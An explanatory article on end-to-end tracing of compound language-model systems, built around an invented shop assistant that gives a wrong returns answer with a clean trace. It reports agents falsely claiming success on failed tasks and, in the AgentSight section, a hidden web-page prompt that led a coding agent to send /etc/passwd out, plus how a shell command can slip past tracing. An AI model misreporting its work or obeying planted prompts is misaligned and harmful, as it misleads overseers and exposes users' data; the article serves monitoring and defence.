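# End-to-end tracing and observability of compound language-model systems

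## What a compound language-model system is and what a trace records

A compound language-model system is software that answers a request through several interacting parts, at least one of them a language model. One example is an assistant that looks up documents, queries a database and runs a safety check before it replies. The term excludes a chatbot that only passes the user's words to a single model and prints the reply. When a compound system gives a bad answer, the answer alone seldom shows which part went wrong, so engineers use tracing. Tracing means recording what each part did for one request and linking the records so that someone can later reconstruct the request from start to finish. Observability is a broader term for how well an outsider can work out what is happening inside a system from the data it emits.

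Matei Zaharia and colleagues popularised the term "compound AI system" in a 2024 post for the Berkeley AI Research lab. According to *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), they meant any system that handles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, and researchers often use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline". Chen, Ye and Wang (2025) write in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* that fine-tuning a model does not produce a compound system, because it changes the model without connecting it to anything else.

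### The components

In an invented example, an online shop runs an assistant for its customers, and one customer asks, "I bought a laptop 20 days ago. Can I still return it?" The shop accepts returns for 30 days, so the right answer is yes.

The question first reaches a router, the component that chooses which model or path handles a request. Routers belong to what *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls control logic, the code that determines which component processes an input and what context it gets. The shop's router classifies the question as easy and picks a small, cheap model.

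The small model runs inside an agent loop: it chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until it has a reply. A model run this way is called an agent, and larger systems have several that hand work to one another. One action the model can choose is to call a retriever, which searches a collection of documents for relevant passages. In the usual design, which Chen and colleagues describe, software cuts the documents into chunks beforehand and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then turns the question into a vector too and returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to it in direction. This comparison measures only how close the subjects are, so a returns policy that the shop withdrew last year can match a question about returning a laptop as well as the current policy does.

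The model can also call tools, which are outside programs such as a search engine, a code interpreter or, here, the shop's order database. A guard model checks the reply before it goes out. Guard models inspect inputs or outputs and can block, change or reroute them. Many assistants also have a memory store that keeps information between conversations, though this one does not.

Lee and colleagues put the general case in mathematical form. A compound system is a directed graph in which each node *i* applies an operation *f* to an input *X* and yields an output *Y*:

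*Yᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ; Θᵢ)*

The parameters Θ include numbers, such as model weights, and text, such as prompts. Node *i* sends its output to node *j* if the condition *cᵢⱼ(τ)* is 1, and does not if it is 0, where τ is the state of the run so far, made up of the query and the intermediate outputs. The input to a node is everything that arrives along edges whose condition is 1.

The designers therefore fix the graph, but the path through it depends on the request. Two customers with nearly the same question can get different models and different documents. The source code contains every possible path, but only a record made during the run can show which path a particular customer's question took and what *X* and *Y* were at each node.

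### Spans, traces and identifiers

A trace consists of spans, each of which describes one timed operation. The *Traces* page of OpenTelemetry, the open-source framework that most of the industry now uses for tracing, lists what a span contains: a name, start and end times, a status, and attributes, which are labelled values such as the address of a server or the ID of an item in a shopping cart. Each span also has its own span ID and a trace ID that it shares with every other span in the request. If the span is part of a larger operation, it records that operation's span ID as its parent ID. A span with no parent is the root, which covers the whole request.

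A trace is the set of all spans that share a trace ID. Each span records its parent, so a program can arrange the spans into a tree even when they come from different machines and arrive out of order. This works only if every component passes the trace ID to the next, which engineers call context propagation. The code that produces the spans is called instrumentation.

Metrics, logs and traces are three common kinds of operating data. A metric is a number that summarises many events over a period, such as the share of requests in the past hour that ended in an error. It does not identify individual customers. A log is a timestamped message, such as "returned 3 passages". OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* points out that logs need not be tied to any particular request. If a thousand customers are asking questions at once, the retriever's log contains a thousand such lines, and without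 a shared identifier there may be no way to tell which one concerned the laptop. A trace records one customer's request and links each step to the step that caused it. Whether that explains the system's behaviour is disputed.

### From control theory to OpenTelemetry

Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term "observability" into control theory around 1960. A system is observable if its outputs over some finite time are enough to determine its hidden internal state. For a car moving at constant speed, repeated readings of position are enough to calculate its speed, but readings of speed alone can never determine its position, because cars at different places would give identical readings. Gilbert (1963) stated more generally that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can determine by measuring the available outputs. For linear systems, engineers can calculate from the equations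 whether a system is observable. Software engineers later adopted the term without this calculation, so they usually discover that a record is missing only when they need it.

Tracing in its present form owes most to Google. A single web search there could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team, so an engineer who saw only that searches had become slow might not know which service to check. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's solution, which the company had by then used for more than two years. Dapper shared ideas with earlier research systems such as Magpie and X-Trace, and its terms, including span, parent ID, root span and trace ID, are still used today. A typical Dapper span covered one remote procedure call, in which one program sends a request to another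 over the network. Google put the recording code into a few libraries that nearly all its programs already shared, so most programmers got traces without doing anything.

Dapper stored the names of procedures and their times, but not the payload (the data sent back and forth), because some of that data was private even from the engineers doing the debugging. Developers could choose to add their own notes. Names and times are very helpful for finding the slow part of a search. They are less helpful when an assistant gives wrong answers, because a retriever can produce the same names and times whether it returns the right policy or the wrong one.

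Two later open-source projects with overlapping aims, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, split the developers who worked on such tools and merged in 2019 to form OpenTelemetry. Benjamin Sigelman, the first author of the Dapper report, was one of its creators. On May 21, 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (2026), which hosts the project, announced OpenTelemetry's graduation, which marks it as ready for widespread production use. By then it had more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies. OpenTelemetry is attractive in practice because a company can instrument its code once and change the product that stores and displays the traces without instrumenting it again. The project also publishes standard names for attributes, including a set for language-model calls.

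### A wrong answer with a clean trace

The shop's assistant tells the customer no. The trace of this invented request is below. Each span is indented under its parent, and times are in milliseconds from when the question arrived.

```
SPAN                          START     END   STATUS
handle_request                    0   1,930   OK
    route_request                 5      60   OK
    agent_loop                   65   1,720   OK
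        model_call_1             70     520   OK
        retrieve_policy         525     700   OK
        look_up_order           705     830   OK
        model_call_2            840   1,710   OK
    guard_check               1,725   1,915   OK
```

In the first model call, the small model requested the returns policy and the order date. The retriever returned three passages. The first was a 14-day returns policy that the shop had since replaced, the second was a page about warranties, and the third was the current 30-day policy. The order tool returned the correct date. In the second call, the model compared the 20 days elapsed with the old 14-day limit and wrote that it was too late to return the laptop. The guard model, which checks for offensive language and leaked personal data, found neither and let the answer through.

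The last column of the tree slightly simplifies the span status. In OpenTelemetry, a span that finishes without an error keeps the default status "Unset", and "Ok" is set only when a developer explicitly marks the operation as successful. Neither status measures the quality of the answer. The retriever, for example, completed its task by returning three passages in 175 milliseconds, whether or not they supported a good answer.

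Conventional monitoring detects errors, delays and outages, and this request had none of them. It took just under two seconds. The shop's metrics counted it as a success, and any alarm for failed requests would not have gone off. The fault was a mismatch between a passage and the shop's actual rules, which does not affect any status or timing. The *Observability primer* gives a similar example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but is still unreliable because customers who click on black shoes do not always get black shoes in their cart.

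Capturing the text of the passages would help a great deal, since a person could then compare the two policies and see which one the answer followed. They would still have to learn, from a date on the document or from the shop, that the 14-day policy was no longer in force.

### Silent failures

A silent failure is a wrong result that a system produces while every component reports success. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, contrast it with loud failures such as crashes and rejected requests, which trigger alerts and so tend to get fixed. They found a silent failure while stress-testing a gateway, a program that passes requests on to several companies' models. Two processes serving the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the later write erased the earlier one. Turns of the conversation disappeared and the replies got worse, but every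 request returned HTTP 200, the web's code for success. Pandey and Singh conclude that silent failures are the most severe kind in such gateways. Their catalogue contains only five failures, two of them silent, so it is weaker evidence for that conclusion than for the distinction between silent and loud failures.

What a bare span tree can reveal depends on the failure. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to keep an appointment until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the appointment first and then finds no free slot. All its tool calls can succeed, but anyone who knows the rule can see the mistake in the order of the spans. In the paper's other case, an expenses agent files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. Those spans all complete in the normal order, so only the text would show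 anything odd, as with the laptop question.

Several studies have measured how often such failures occur, though none covers deployed assistants in general. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of simulated customer-service tasks, in which a program checks the final state of the database. Agents claimed to have completed the job in 47% of failed retail runs and 45% of failed airline runs, or about one in ten of all runs in each domain. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, they did so in 3% of failed runs. Advani calls this false success. It differs slightly from the laptop case, in which the assistant misinformed the customer without claiming to have done anything. For coding agents, *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5 submitted a solution in all five attempts at 19 out of 50 tasks and solved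 none of them, so agreement between repeated runs would have been misleading. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks, all on security-focused tasks.

One remedy is to have another language model read each run and judge it. Advani tried five judges on the customer-service runs, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident closing messages misled them. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the best achievable score may have changed. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reports better results from checks against evidence. When plausible but wrong outputs were planted, systems without a verifier returned silent failures 13.2% to 17.6% of the time, and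 adding one reduced that rate to zero for the faults tested. In the same benchmark, tracing gave people a record to examine afterwards, but switching it off left task success unchanged.

Someone still has to notice a failure before examining its trace. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, kept full records of 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests. Wu selected only incidents with a silent phase, so the study cannot show what share of failures are silent. People reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of the incidents, after between 13 hours and 60 days. In one incident, a logging bug put an error page into a cache, and a language model later in the pipeline turned it into a news digest about a fictitious "Hugging Face platform crisis". Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible", meaning that the error reaches the user as fluent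 but false text. The customer with the laptop similarly got a polite answer that cited a real document. Unless that customer knows the returns policy and complains, the shop has no particular reason to open the trace.

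## What to record at each component

Suppose the customer does complain, and an engineer at the shop opens the trace. The span tree alone will not help, so the diagnosis depends on which attributes the shop chose to record before the question arrived. Many unrecorded facts are hard to recover later, because the shop may have rebuilt its document index and the vendor may have replaced the model.

In Lee and colleagues' equation, a component turns an input *X* into an output *Y* using parameters Θ. This suggests, as a rough rule, that each span should contain the input, the output and enough detail to identify the version of Θ in use at the time. If the component chooses what happens next, the span should also contain the choice and the basis for it. Researchers have measured how much worse diagnosis gets when a trace omits the inputs, but privacy rules limit how much text a company can store.

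### The model call

A program usually requests a model by a general name, and the vendor chooses which version to run. In Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), for example, a program requests `gpt-4o` and gets its answer from `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. The span should record both names. If answers get worse without a code change, a change in the version name is one of the first things to look for.

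The recorded input should be the whole text that reached the model, including the system instructions, the earlier messages in order, any retrieved passages and any tool results. The program assembles this text for each call, so the prompt template in the source code can't replace it. In the laptop case, the recorded input to the second call would show that the current policy reached the model. The input should also include the list of available tools. Without it, nobody can tell whether a model that didn't use the order database had access to it.

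Settings matter most to someone who wants to run the call again. They include the temperature (which controls how random the output is), the maximum length of the reply, and the seed (a number that starts the random choices). Even with the same settings, the second run may differ. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, repeating the seed only makes the same result more likely.

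For output, the span should record the reply, the reason the model stopped, and the token counts. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models process and vendors bill for.) A reply that breaks off mid-sentence with the stop reason `length` hit its size limit, which is simple to fix. A sudden rise in input tokens often means that a long tool result or an old conversation has got into the prompt. Vendors count tokens differently, and some report both a used and a billable number. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry's rule is to record the billable number, and to omit the field if the program could only estimate it.

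### The retriever

A model often rewrites the customer's question before it reaches the retriever, so recording the query the retriever receives shows whether the search was for the right thing. The identifiers of the returned documents show whether the right one was found, and their scores show how far it ranked above or below the others. Their order is also worth recording, because many programs pass only the first few passages to the model.

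The span should record the version of the index, which engineers often forget. An index is a snapshot of a document collection, so the same query can return different passages before and after a rebuild. If an engineer repeats the laptop search a month later and gets the 30-day policy, the original search may have been faulty, or someone may have cleaned up the collection since. The version, or at least the build date, helps the engineer distinguish between these explanations. The span should also name the embedding model, which turns text into vectors, because scores from different embedding models are not comparable.

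### The router and the guard model

A router's span should record the available options, the one it chose and the reason, such as a difficulty score. Listing the options helps show whether the router could have made a better choice. If the large model was unavailable when the laptop question arrived, sending it to the small model was not a routing error.

Outages are the usual cause of silent fallback, in which the router's first choice of model fails and the software switches to another without reporting the switch. The customer still gets an answer, so the request counts as a success. Unless the span records the first choice, the error that ruled it out and the replacement, an engineer may spend a long time examining the replacement's prompt without knowing that the router had first chosen another model.

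For a guard model, the useful fields are the score, the threshold in force and the action taken (allow, block, change or reroute). The score can't be interpreted without the threshold, because a reply that scores 0.48 narrowly passes at a threshold of 0.5 but would fail if the shop later lowered it to 0.4. When a guard changes a reply, the span needs the text before and after, or engineers will blame the model for leaving out words that the guard removed. The span should also list what the guard checked for. In the laptop case, an engineer could see from that list that the guard had not compared the answer with the returns policy.

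### Tools and the agent loop

For a tool call, the arguments show what the model sent and the result shows what the tool returned. Comparing the two often shows which component caused a failure. For example, if the customer wrote 5521 and the assistant looked up order 5512, the error is in the arguments, not the database.

Side effects, meaning changes the tool made outside the system, need their own field because the result may not show them. Suppose the shop adds a refund tool, and a call to it times out. The span records an error and no result, but the payment company may already have sent the money. If the agent tries again, the customer could get two refunds. Recording each refund's ID, or the key the payment company uses to recognise a repeated request, would show whether the second call created a new refund.

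The trace should record a turn number for each cycle of the agent loop and the reason the loop ended. A loop can end because the model produced a final reply, because it reached a limit on turns, time or money, or because a person cancelled it. These endings can look alike from outside, since an agent that hits its limit may still send a reply based on unfinished work, and its last model call will have the usual stop reason, `stop`. That reason applies only to the text generated in that call, so the program running the loop has to record separately why it made no further calls.

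### OpenTelemetry's shared names

If every team invents its own names for these fields, the tools that read traces cannot interpret them. One program might store its token count under `llm.usage.total_tokens` while a dashboard searches for a name beginning with `gen_ai`. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, warns that the dashboard then shows zeros without reporting an error.

A semantic convention is an agreed name and meaning for a field. An OpenTelemetry group has been working on conventions for generative AI since April 2024, and their names begin with `gen_ai`. Each type of operation has its own span. A model call normally produces a `chat` span. Other spans include `embeddings` for turning text into vectors, `retrieval` for searches and `execute_tool` for tools. An `invoke_agent` span covers one run of an agent, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent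 and framework spans* gives it fields for the agent's name, its version and the conversation it belongs to. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the resulting trace for Copilot, a coding assistant, with one `invoke_agent` span at the top and, beneath it, a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool.

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs. The agent and the tool's server are separate programs, and by default each produces its own trace. The MCP conventions define a client span on the agent's side and a server span on the tool's side, and the server span nests under the client span if both sides pass the trace ID along. The conventions also define fields for the protocol version and the session. If the agent's own instrumentation already records the tool call, the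 MCP instrumentation adds its fields to that span instead of creating a second one.

OpenTelemetry also defines an event for evaluations, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`. An event is a timestamped record of something that happened at one moment. This one holds a score, a label and an explanation, so a relevance check might store a score of 0.85 and the label "relevant". Wang (2026) stresses in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry only carries the score and that another program has to do the judging. The quality of the judging therefore still matters. A relevance check on the laptop question could easily give the old policy a high score, because that policy is about returns.

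The conventions assign each field a requirement level, from required to opt-in. For a model call, only the operation and the provider are always required. Instrumentation should normally also record the names of the two models, the settings, the token counts and the stop reason when it can. The text of prompts and replies, tool arguments and tool results are opt-in because they may contain private data. The retriever's query and document list are also opt-in, even though the list need contain only identifiers and scores. By default, the shop's trace would therefore include model names and token counts, but it would show which policies the retriever returned only if someone at the shop had turned on recording of the document list before the question arrived.

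### From version 1.37 to a separate repository

The conventions have changed quickly. Greptime lists what each release added:

| Version | Main changes for generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | Three fields for instructions, input and output replace one event per message; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | Evaluation event; tool definitions and details of tool calls |
| 1.39 | MCP conventions |
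| 1.40 | Retrieval span; counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Workflow span; counts of reasoning tokens; separate spans for remote and local agents; tool's name required in the span name |

Version 1.37 made long conversations much easier to search, because a reader no longer had to collect dozens of small events to see what the model received. Version 1.40 matters most for the laptop question because it added a retrieval span to the conventions. Before that, a team that wanted to record which documents the system retrieved had to make up its own format.

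Upgrading a library does not necessarily add the new fields. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry told libraries that already used version 1.36 or earlier to keep their old output by default. A team gets the newer format by setting `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. According to Groves, as of May 2026 even OpenTelemetry's own Python instrumentation produced a format derived from version 1.28 unless someone changed that setting.

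In 2026 OpenTelemetry moved this work out of its main conventions and into a new repository, created on May 5 (OpenTelemetry, 2026). It completed the move in June with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions. The old web page now contains only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, that links to the new location. The list of operations has since grown again, and by August it included planning and memory.

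### Are the conventions stable?

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions appear to be still in development, though sources disagree. Wang checked their new repository on August 21 and found them still marked "Development", with no official release. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, a consultancy's assessment, also describes every one of them as in Development. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported on June 22 that the group had "stabilized" the conventions that month and released a stable specification. Shah's sample code gives another reason to doubt that report, because it uses `gen_ai.system`, a field that version 1.37 had replaced. The conventions moved to the new repository in the same month as Shah's article, which may explain the mistake.

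There has been no sign of a stable release since August. After OpenTelemetry graduated in May, its blog announced version 1 of several other parts of the project, but not of these conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), a blog post from November, describes a trial in which AI agents write instrumentation to fit the conventions and engineers review it.

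"Development" means that names and structures can still change, although several agent frameworks and coding assistants already follow the conventions. A search written for this year's field names could therefore miss last year's traces. Teams can reduce this risk by keeping to one version of the conventions and storing its number with each trace. Microsoft's agent framework for .NET, for example, specifies the version in its source code.

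### OpenInference and other dialects

Several companies needed names for these fields before OpenTelemetry had any. Arize AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, developed OpenInference, a set of conventions and instrumentation libraries. OpenInference uses OpenTelemetry's spans and trace IDs, so the same software can transmit its traces, but it names the fields differently. Groves reports that it writes names beginning with `llm` by default. When it receives data from a framework that already follows OpenTelemetry's conventions, its adapter replaces the `gen_ai` names with its own, so a tool that relies on the standard names finds none of them.

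Groves works at Datadog, a competitor of Arize AI, and presents the comparison as a personal ranking. Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance* describes a conversion that writes both sets of names. It also describes a test that runs the libraries against mock model services and lists which standard fields are present or missing. So a team can use OpenInference and keep the standard names if it turns on the conversion and checks the output.

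OpenInference labels each span with a kind. Its kinds include guardrail, which OpenTelemetry's list of operations lacks, so OpenInference covers more of the shop's system in this respect.

Other products differ in less obvious ways. In Groves's survey, OpenLIT recorded tool calls as attributes of the parent span, so they did not appear as separate steps in the tree. Spring AI used the right names but stored every value as text, including token counts, which must be converted to numbers before a dashboard can add them up. Groves advises teams to look at the raw spans regardless of what a product claims about compatibility. OpenTelemetry's Weaver program compares recorded fields with the official list. Checking is especially worthwhile when a language model has written the instrumentation. Most of the code such models were trained on predates version 1.37, so they tend to reproduce the old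 names unless given the current documentation.

### What a team has to add

OpenTelemetry's conventions are most complete for model calls and thinnest for routers and guard models.

| Component | Has standard names | The team must add |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Both model names, settings, input, output, token counts, stop reason | Version of the prompt template |
| Retriever | Data source, query, document identifiers and scores | Index version, dates of documents |
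| Tool | Name, arguments, result | Side effects |
| Agent loop | Agent's name and version, conversation | Turn number, reason for stopping |
| Router | No operation of its own | Options, choice, reason, fallback |
| Guard model | No operation of its own | Checks, threshold, action |

Some of these gaps are partly covered. An engineer can often work out the turn number from the start times of the model calls, though this gets difficult when an agent runs several at once. The model names on the next call show what the router chose, but not its other options, and they may not show a fallback. According to OpenTelemetry, the recorded provider may differ from the company whose model answered if an intermediary passes requests on to several vendors. A guard that is a language model can have a `chat` span, and the evaluation event could hold its score, but neither the span nor the event has a field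 for the threshold or for what the guard did to the reply.

The conventions permit custom operation names where no standard one fits, so a team can fill these gaps without leaving the standard. Vendors do this already. The trace viewer of Wang's company, TrueFoundry, displays guardrail steps as spans alongside the model calls. The shop could record its router and guard like this, with a prefix of its own to avoid clashes with future official names:

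```
route_request
    gen_ai.operation.name     route
    shop.router.options       small, large
    shop.router.choice        small
    shop.router.reason        difficulty 0.17, limit 0.40
    shop.router.fallback      false

guard_check
    gen_ai.operation.name     guard
    shop.guard.checks         offensive_language, personal_data
    shop.guard.scores         0.01, 0.02
    shop.guard.thresholds     0.50, 0.50
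    shop.guard.action         allow
```

The router rated the question as easy and selected the small model for that reason. The guard's scores were far from its thresholds, so a stricter setting would not have stopped the wrong answer.

### The retriever's span for the laptop question

The retriever's span below includes the opt-in fields and a few additions from the shop. OpenTelemetry suggests naming it `retrieval shop_policies`, but the shop has kept its own name.

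```
retrieve_policy
    gen_ai.operation.name          retrieval
    gen_ai.data_source.id          shop_policies
    gen_ai.retrieval.query.text    time limit for returning a laptop
    gen_ai.retrieval.documents
        1.  id pol_0117    score 0.91    valid_until 2025-09-30
        2.  id war_0042    score 0.86    valid_until none
        3.  id pol_0203    score 0.84    valid_until none
    shop.index.built               2026-11-02
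```

The model's query is sensible, and the standard fields for the documents show no obvious problem. The scores measure only how close each document's subject is to the query, but an engineer who sees only `pol_0117` and its high score of 0.91 at the top of the results would conclude that the search went well.

The `valid_until` field exposes the problem by showing that the first document expired on September 30, 2025, more than a year before the customer asked. The shop added this field itself. OpenTelemetry's minimum for each document is an identifier and a score, though a date can be added. Without the date, the engineer could still look up `pol_0117` and read it, if nobody had deleted or edited it in the meantime.

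The index's build date narrows down the cause. The shop built the index on November 2, 2026, 13 months after the old policy expired, and the index also contains the current policy. The program that builds the index must therefore have included an expired document, and it will do so again at the next rebuild unless someone changes it to leave out expired documents. If the shop had last built the index in August 2025, when the old policy was still in force, a rebuild would probably fix the problem.

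All this assumes that the shop's documents have expiry dates. Many companies replace a policy by uploading a new file and leaving the old one in place. The retriever then has no expiry date to record, and the shop would have to add these dates to its documents before a trace could show that one was out of date.

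## Where to capture the data and how to keep one request connected

The shop can record `valid_until` only because its own search code reads the date along with each document. A recorder between the assistant and the model would capture the text of the three passages but not their expiry dates, because the assistant never sends those to the model. So the place where a team collects its data limits what a trace can contain. There are four main places, and for the laptop question they would give different records:

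| Capture point | Would record | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | All eight spans, plus any fields the shop adds | Anything the code does not report |
| Gateway for model calls | Both of the agent's model calls, with their text | The document search, the router's reasons |
| Model provider's export | The calls to that provider's models | The shop's own components, other providers' models |
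| Operating system | Text sent to the model, programs started, files opened, network connections | Choices made inside one program, such as the router's |

Many teams need more than one of these, and they then have to join the records.

### Application code and gateways

Instrumentation in application code runs inside the components, so it can record a value that exists only in memory, such as the router's difficulty score. But it misses anything the code doesn't report. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command is enough to escape this kind of tracing. For example, if a coding agent runs a shell command that starts a script, and the script deletes a file, the agent's trace may show only one successful tool call. Wong and Chen (2026) note in *ExecWeave* that a trace can also contain a command that never ran, because the framework recorded the model's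 request and not the process itself.

A gateway can record all of a company's model calls as it forwards them to the vendors, and developers only have to change the address to which their programs send requests. The gateway in Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* logs every model or MCP call that passes through it, including calls from uninstrumented scripts and tool calls that a policy denied. A gateway can't log calls that a program sends directly to the vendor, or work that happens between the calls it forwards. To find out which shell command took up 60% of a coding agent's time, for example, an engineer also needs the agent's own spans, according to Snowflake's *Add telemetry to your agent harness*.

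Field names can differ between the two sets of spans. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry* says that its gateway follows the `gen_ai` conventions, but the gateway stores the vendor's name under `gen_ai.model.provider` instead of the standard `gen_ai.provider.name`.

### The provider's own export

On October 14, 2026, Anthropic started a public beta that sends traces from its servers to the customer's tracing product. *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how to turn it on. For direct model calls and for Managed Agents, whose loop runs on Anthropic's side, an administrator enters a destination in the Claude Console. Anthropic's code libraries export traces automatically. Each agent turn, model call and tool use arrives in OpenTelemetry's format with its timing, token counts and identifiers. In November, Daws (2026) reported another supported destination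 in *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces*.

The export is most useful for Managed Agents, because a customer cannot instrument a loop that another company runs. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a similar export for Agentforce agents, but customers have to fetch the traces one at a time. Neither company can export what happened in a retriever or guard model on the customer's own machines.

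### AgentSight

AgentSight records an agent from outside its code. Zheng and colleagues reason that agent frameworks change constantly, but that any agent has to use the network to reach its model and the kernel (the core of the operating system) to start programs or open files. They place their recorders at those two boundaries with eBPF, a technology that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. The method has four steps:

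1. AgentSight reads the model traffic. Agents encrypt this traffic before sending it, so AgentSight attaches probes to the functions `SSL_read` and `SSL_write` in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, where the text is still readable. It also reassembles replies that arrive in fragments.
2. Other probes record system events, such as a new process, an opened file or a network connection. A filter in the kernel discards events that do not come from the agent or from a process it started, directly or indirectly.
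3. AgentSight matches the two streams using three clues: which process started which, whether an event closely followed a model's reply (within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds), and whether a filename, web address or command from the reply reappears in the event.
4. A second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst, reads the combined record and returns a written assessment with a confidence score.

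In one test, a coding agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send the system file `/etc/passwd` to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model then identified the attack because the agent's actions did not fit its task. In another test, AgentSight detected that an agent was repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments. In a test with a team of six coding agents, it showed that some were waiting for files others had locked.

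These case studies show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the second model flags harmless runs. Their claim of less than 3% overhead is also slightly generous. They ran three tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, three times each with and without AgentSight. The slowdown averaged 2.9%, but was 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling.

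### ExecWeave

Wong and Chen worry about wrong matches. If two agents start similar programs at almost the same time, matching by time can blame one agent for what the other did. Their system, ExecWeave, keeps the agent's reports and the operating system's observations as separate evidence, and links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits. For a command *s*, let *K(s)* be the set of compatible processes it observed. The link *φ* is then:

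*φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and no link otherwise*

A process is compatible if, for example, its program name matches the command. The search lasts up to three seconds by default, and stops earlier if the tool call ends or the agent issues another command. If two processes are compatible, ExecWeave makes no link, even if one seems more likely. It labels each link "inferred" and "non-causal", and a reader can inspect the events behind it.

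This rule can still fail when the collector misses the right process. When Wong and Chen removed the true process from a test record but left a similar one, ExecWeave could link the command to the wrong process. ExecWeave's portable collector checks for processes at intervals and can miss short ones, so a missing event is weak evidence that nothing happened. It caught 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and none when it checked every 500.

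The portable collector also slows programs down substantially. In tests of mostly file operations and short processes, it increased the median running time by 409% for the smallest job, from 0.09 to 0.47 seconds, and by 62% for the longest, from about 4.1 to 6.7 seconds. These percentages are not directly comparable with AgentSight's because the workloads differed. Wong and Chen offer ExecWeave as a more careful way to label evidence and do not claim it performs better than AgentSight. Both tools record only activity on the machine where they run. If an agent uses an MCP server run by another company, they can record the agent's connection to it but not what the server does.

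### The traceparent header

Matching by time and program name is a fallback for components that share no trace ID. Components that do pass it on usually use `traceparent`, a format that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardised. It has four fields, separated by hyphens:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c07e92d45b8f13-2f9a6c01e8b34d57-01

version        00                                  version of the format
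trace-id       7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c07e92d45b8f13    same for the whole request
parent-id      2f9a6c01e8b34d57                    the sender's current span
trace-flags    01                                  the sender is recording
```

In an HTTP call, `traceparent` is a header. When the shop's assistant calls the order database's server, the header's third field contains the ID of the `look_up_order` span. The server starts its own span with the same trace ID and stores the ID from the third field as that span's parent ID. If the server then calls another server, it sends the same trace ID but puts its own span's ID in the third field.

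The sender may finish long before a worker picks up the message from a queue, so the sender has to store the `traceparent` text with the message. Build systems have a similar problem when one build triggers another. Buildkite's *Trace propagation across triggered builds* describes a service that passes the context automatically, so spans from both builds share a trace.

An MCP server on the same machine often communicates with the agent through standard input and output, which have no headers. OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions therefore put `traceparent` in the message's `params._meta` field. The server must then pass it on to whatever it calls. The server described in Apollo GraphQL's *OpenTelemetry Integration* passes it to the data services behind it, but exports no traces until someone configures a destination.

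When an agent starts another agent (a sub-agent), the sub-agent's first span should have the tool call that started it as its parent. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, puts a sub-agent's spans under that tool call. It also passes the trace context to the separate process that runs the agent.

Support for passing on trace context is uneven. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, adds the `traceparent` header to a model call only if the connection to the model's vendor accepts custom headers, and it does not pass on trace context from plugins.

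### Parents and links

A span can have only one parent, but OpenTelemetry links can connect it to any number of other spans, including spans in other traces. A parent is the natural choice when an operation is part of the caller's work, especially if the caller waits for the result. The retriever's span therefore belongs under the agent loop's.

A link is better when an operation has several causes or continues after the request has ended. Suppose the shop processes refunds in nightly batches, and one batch contains refunds from 200 conversations. Making any one conversation the parent would hide the other 199, so the batch should have its own trace with 200 links. However, a search for one customer's trace ID will not return the batch. The engineer has to follow the link, which some trace viewers make easy to overlook.

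### When one agent delegates to another

Parents and links record which operation led to another, but not whose authority an agent was using. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) defines a delegation as a lasting permission that a person or service gives to an agent. One delegation can cover many traces, and a trace can contain actions under several delegations.

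In one of their examples, an agent reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft summary there and writes a report. Each action has its own trace. The actions look like one job when grouped by time, two when grouped by tool and five when grouped by trace, and nothing in the record rules out any of these.

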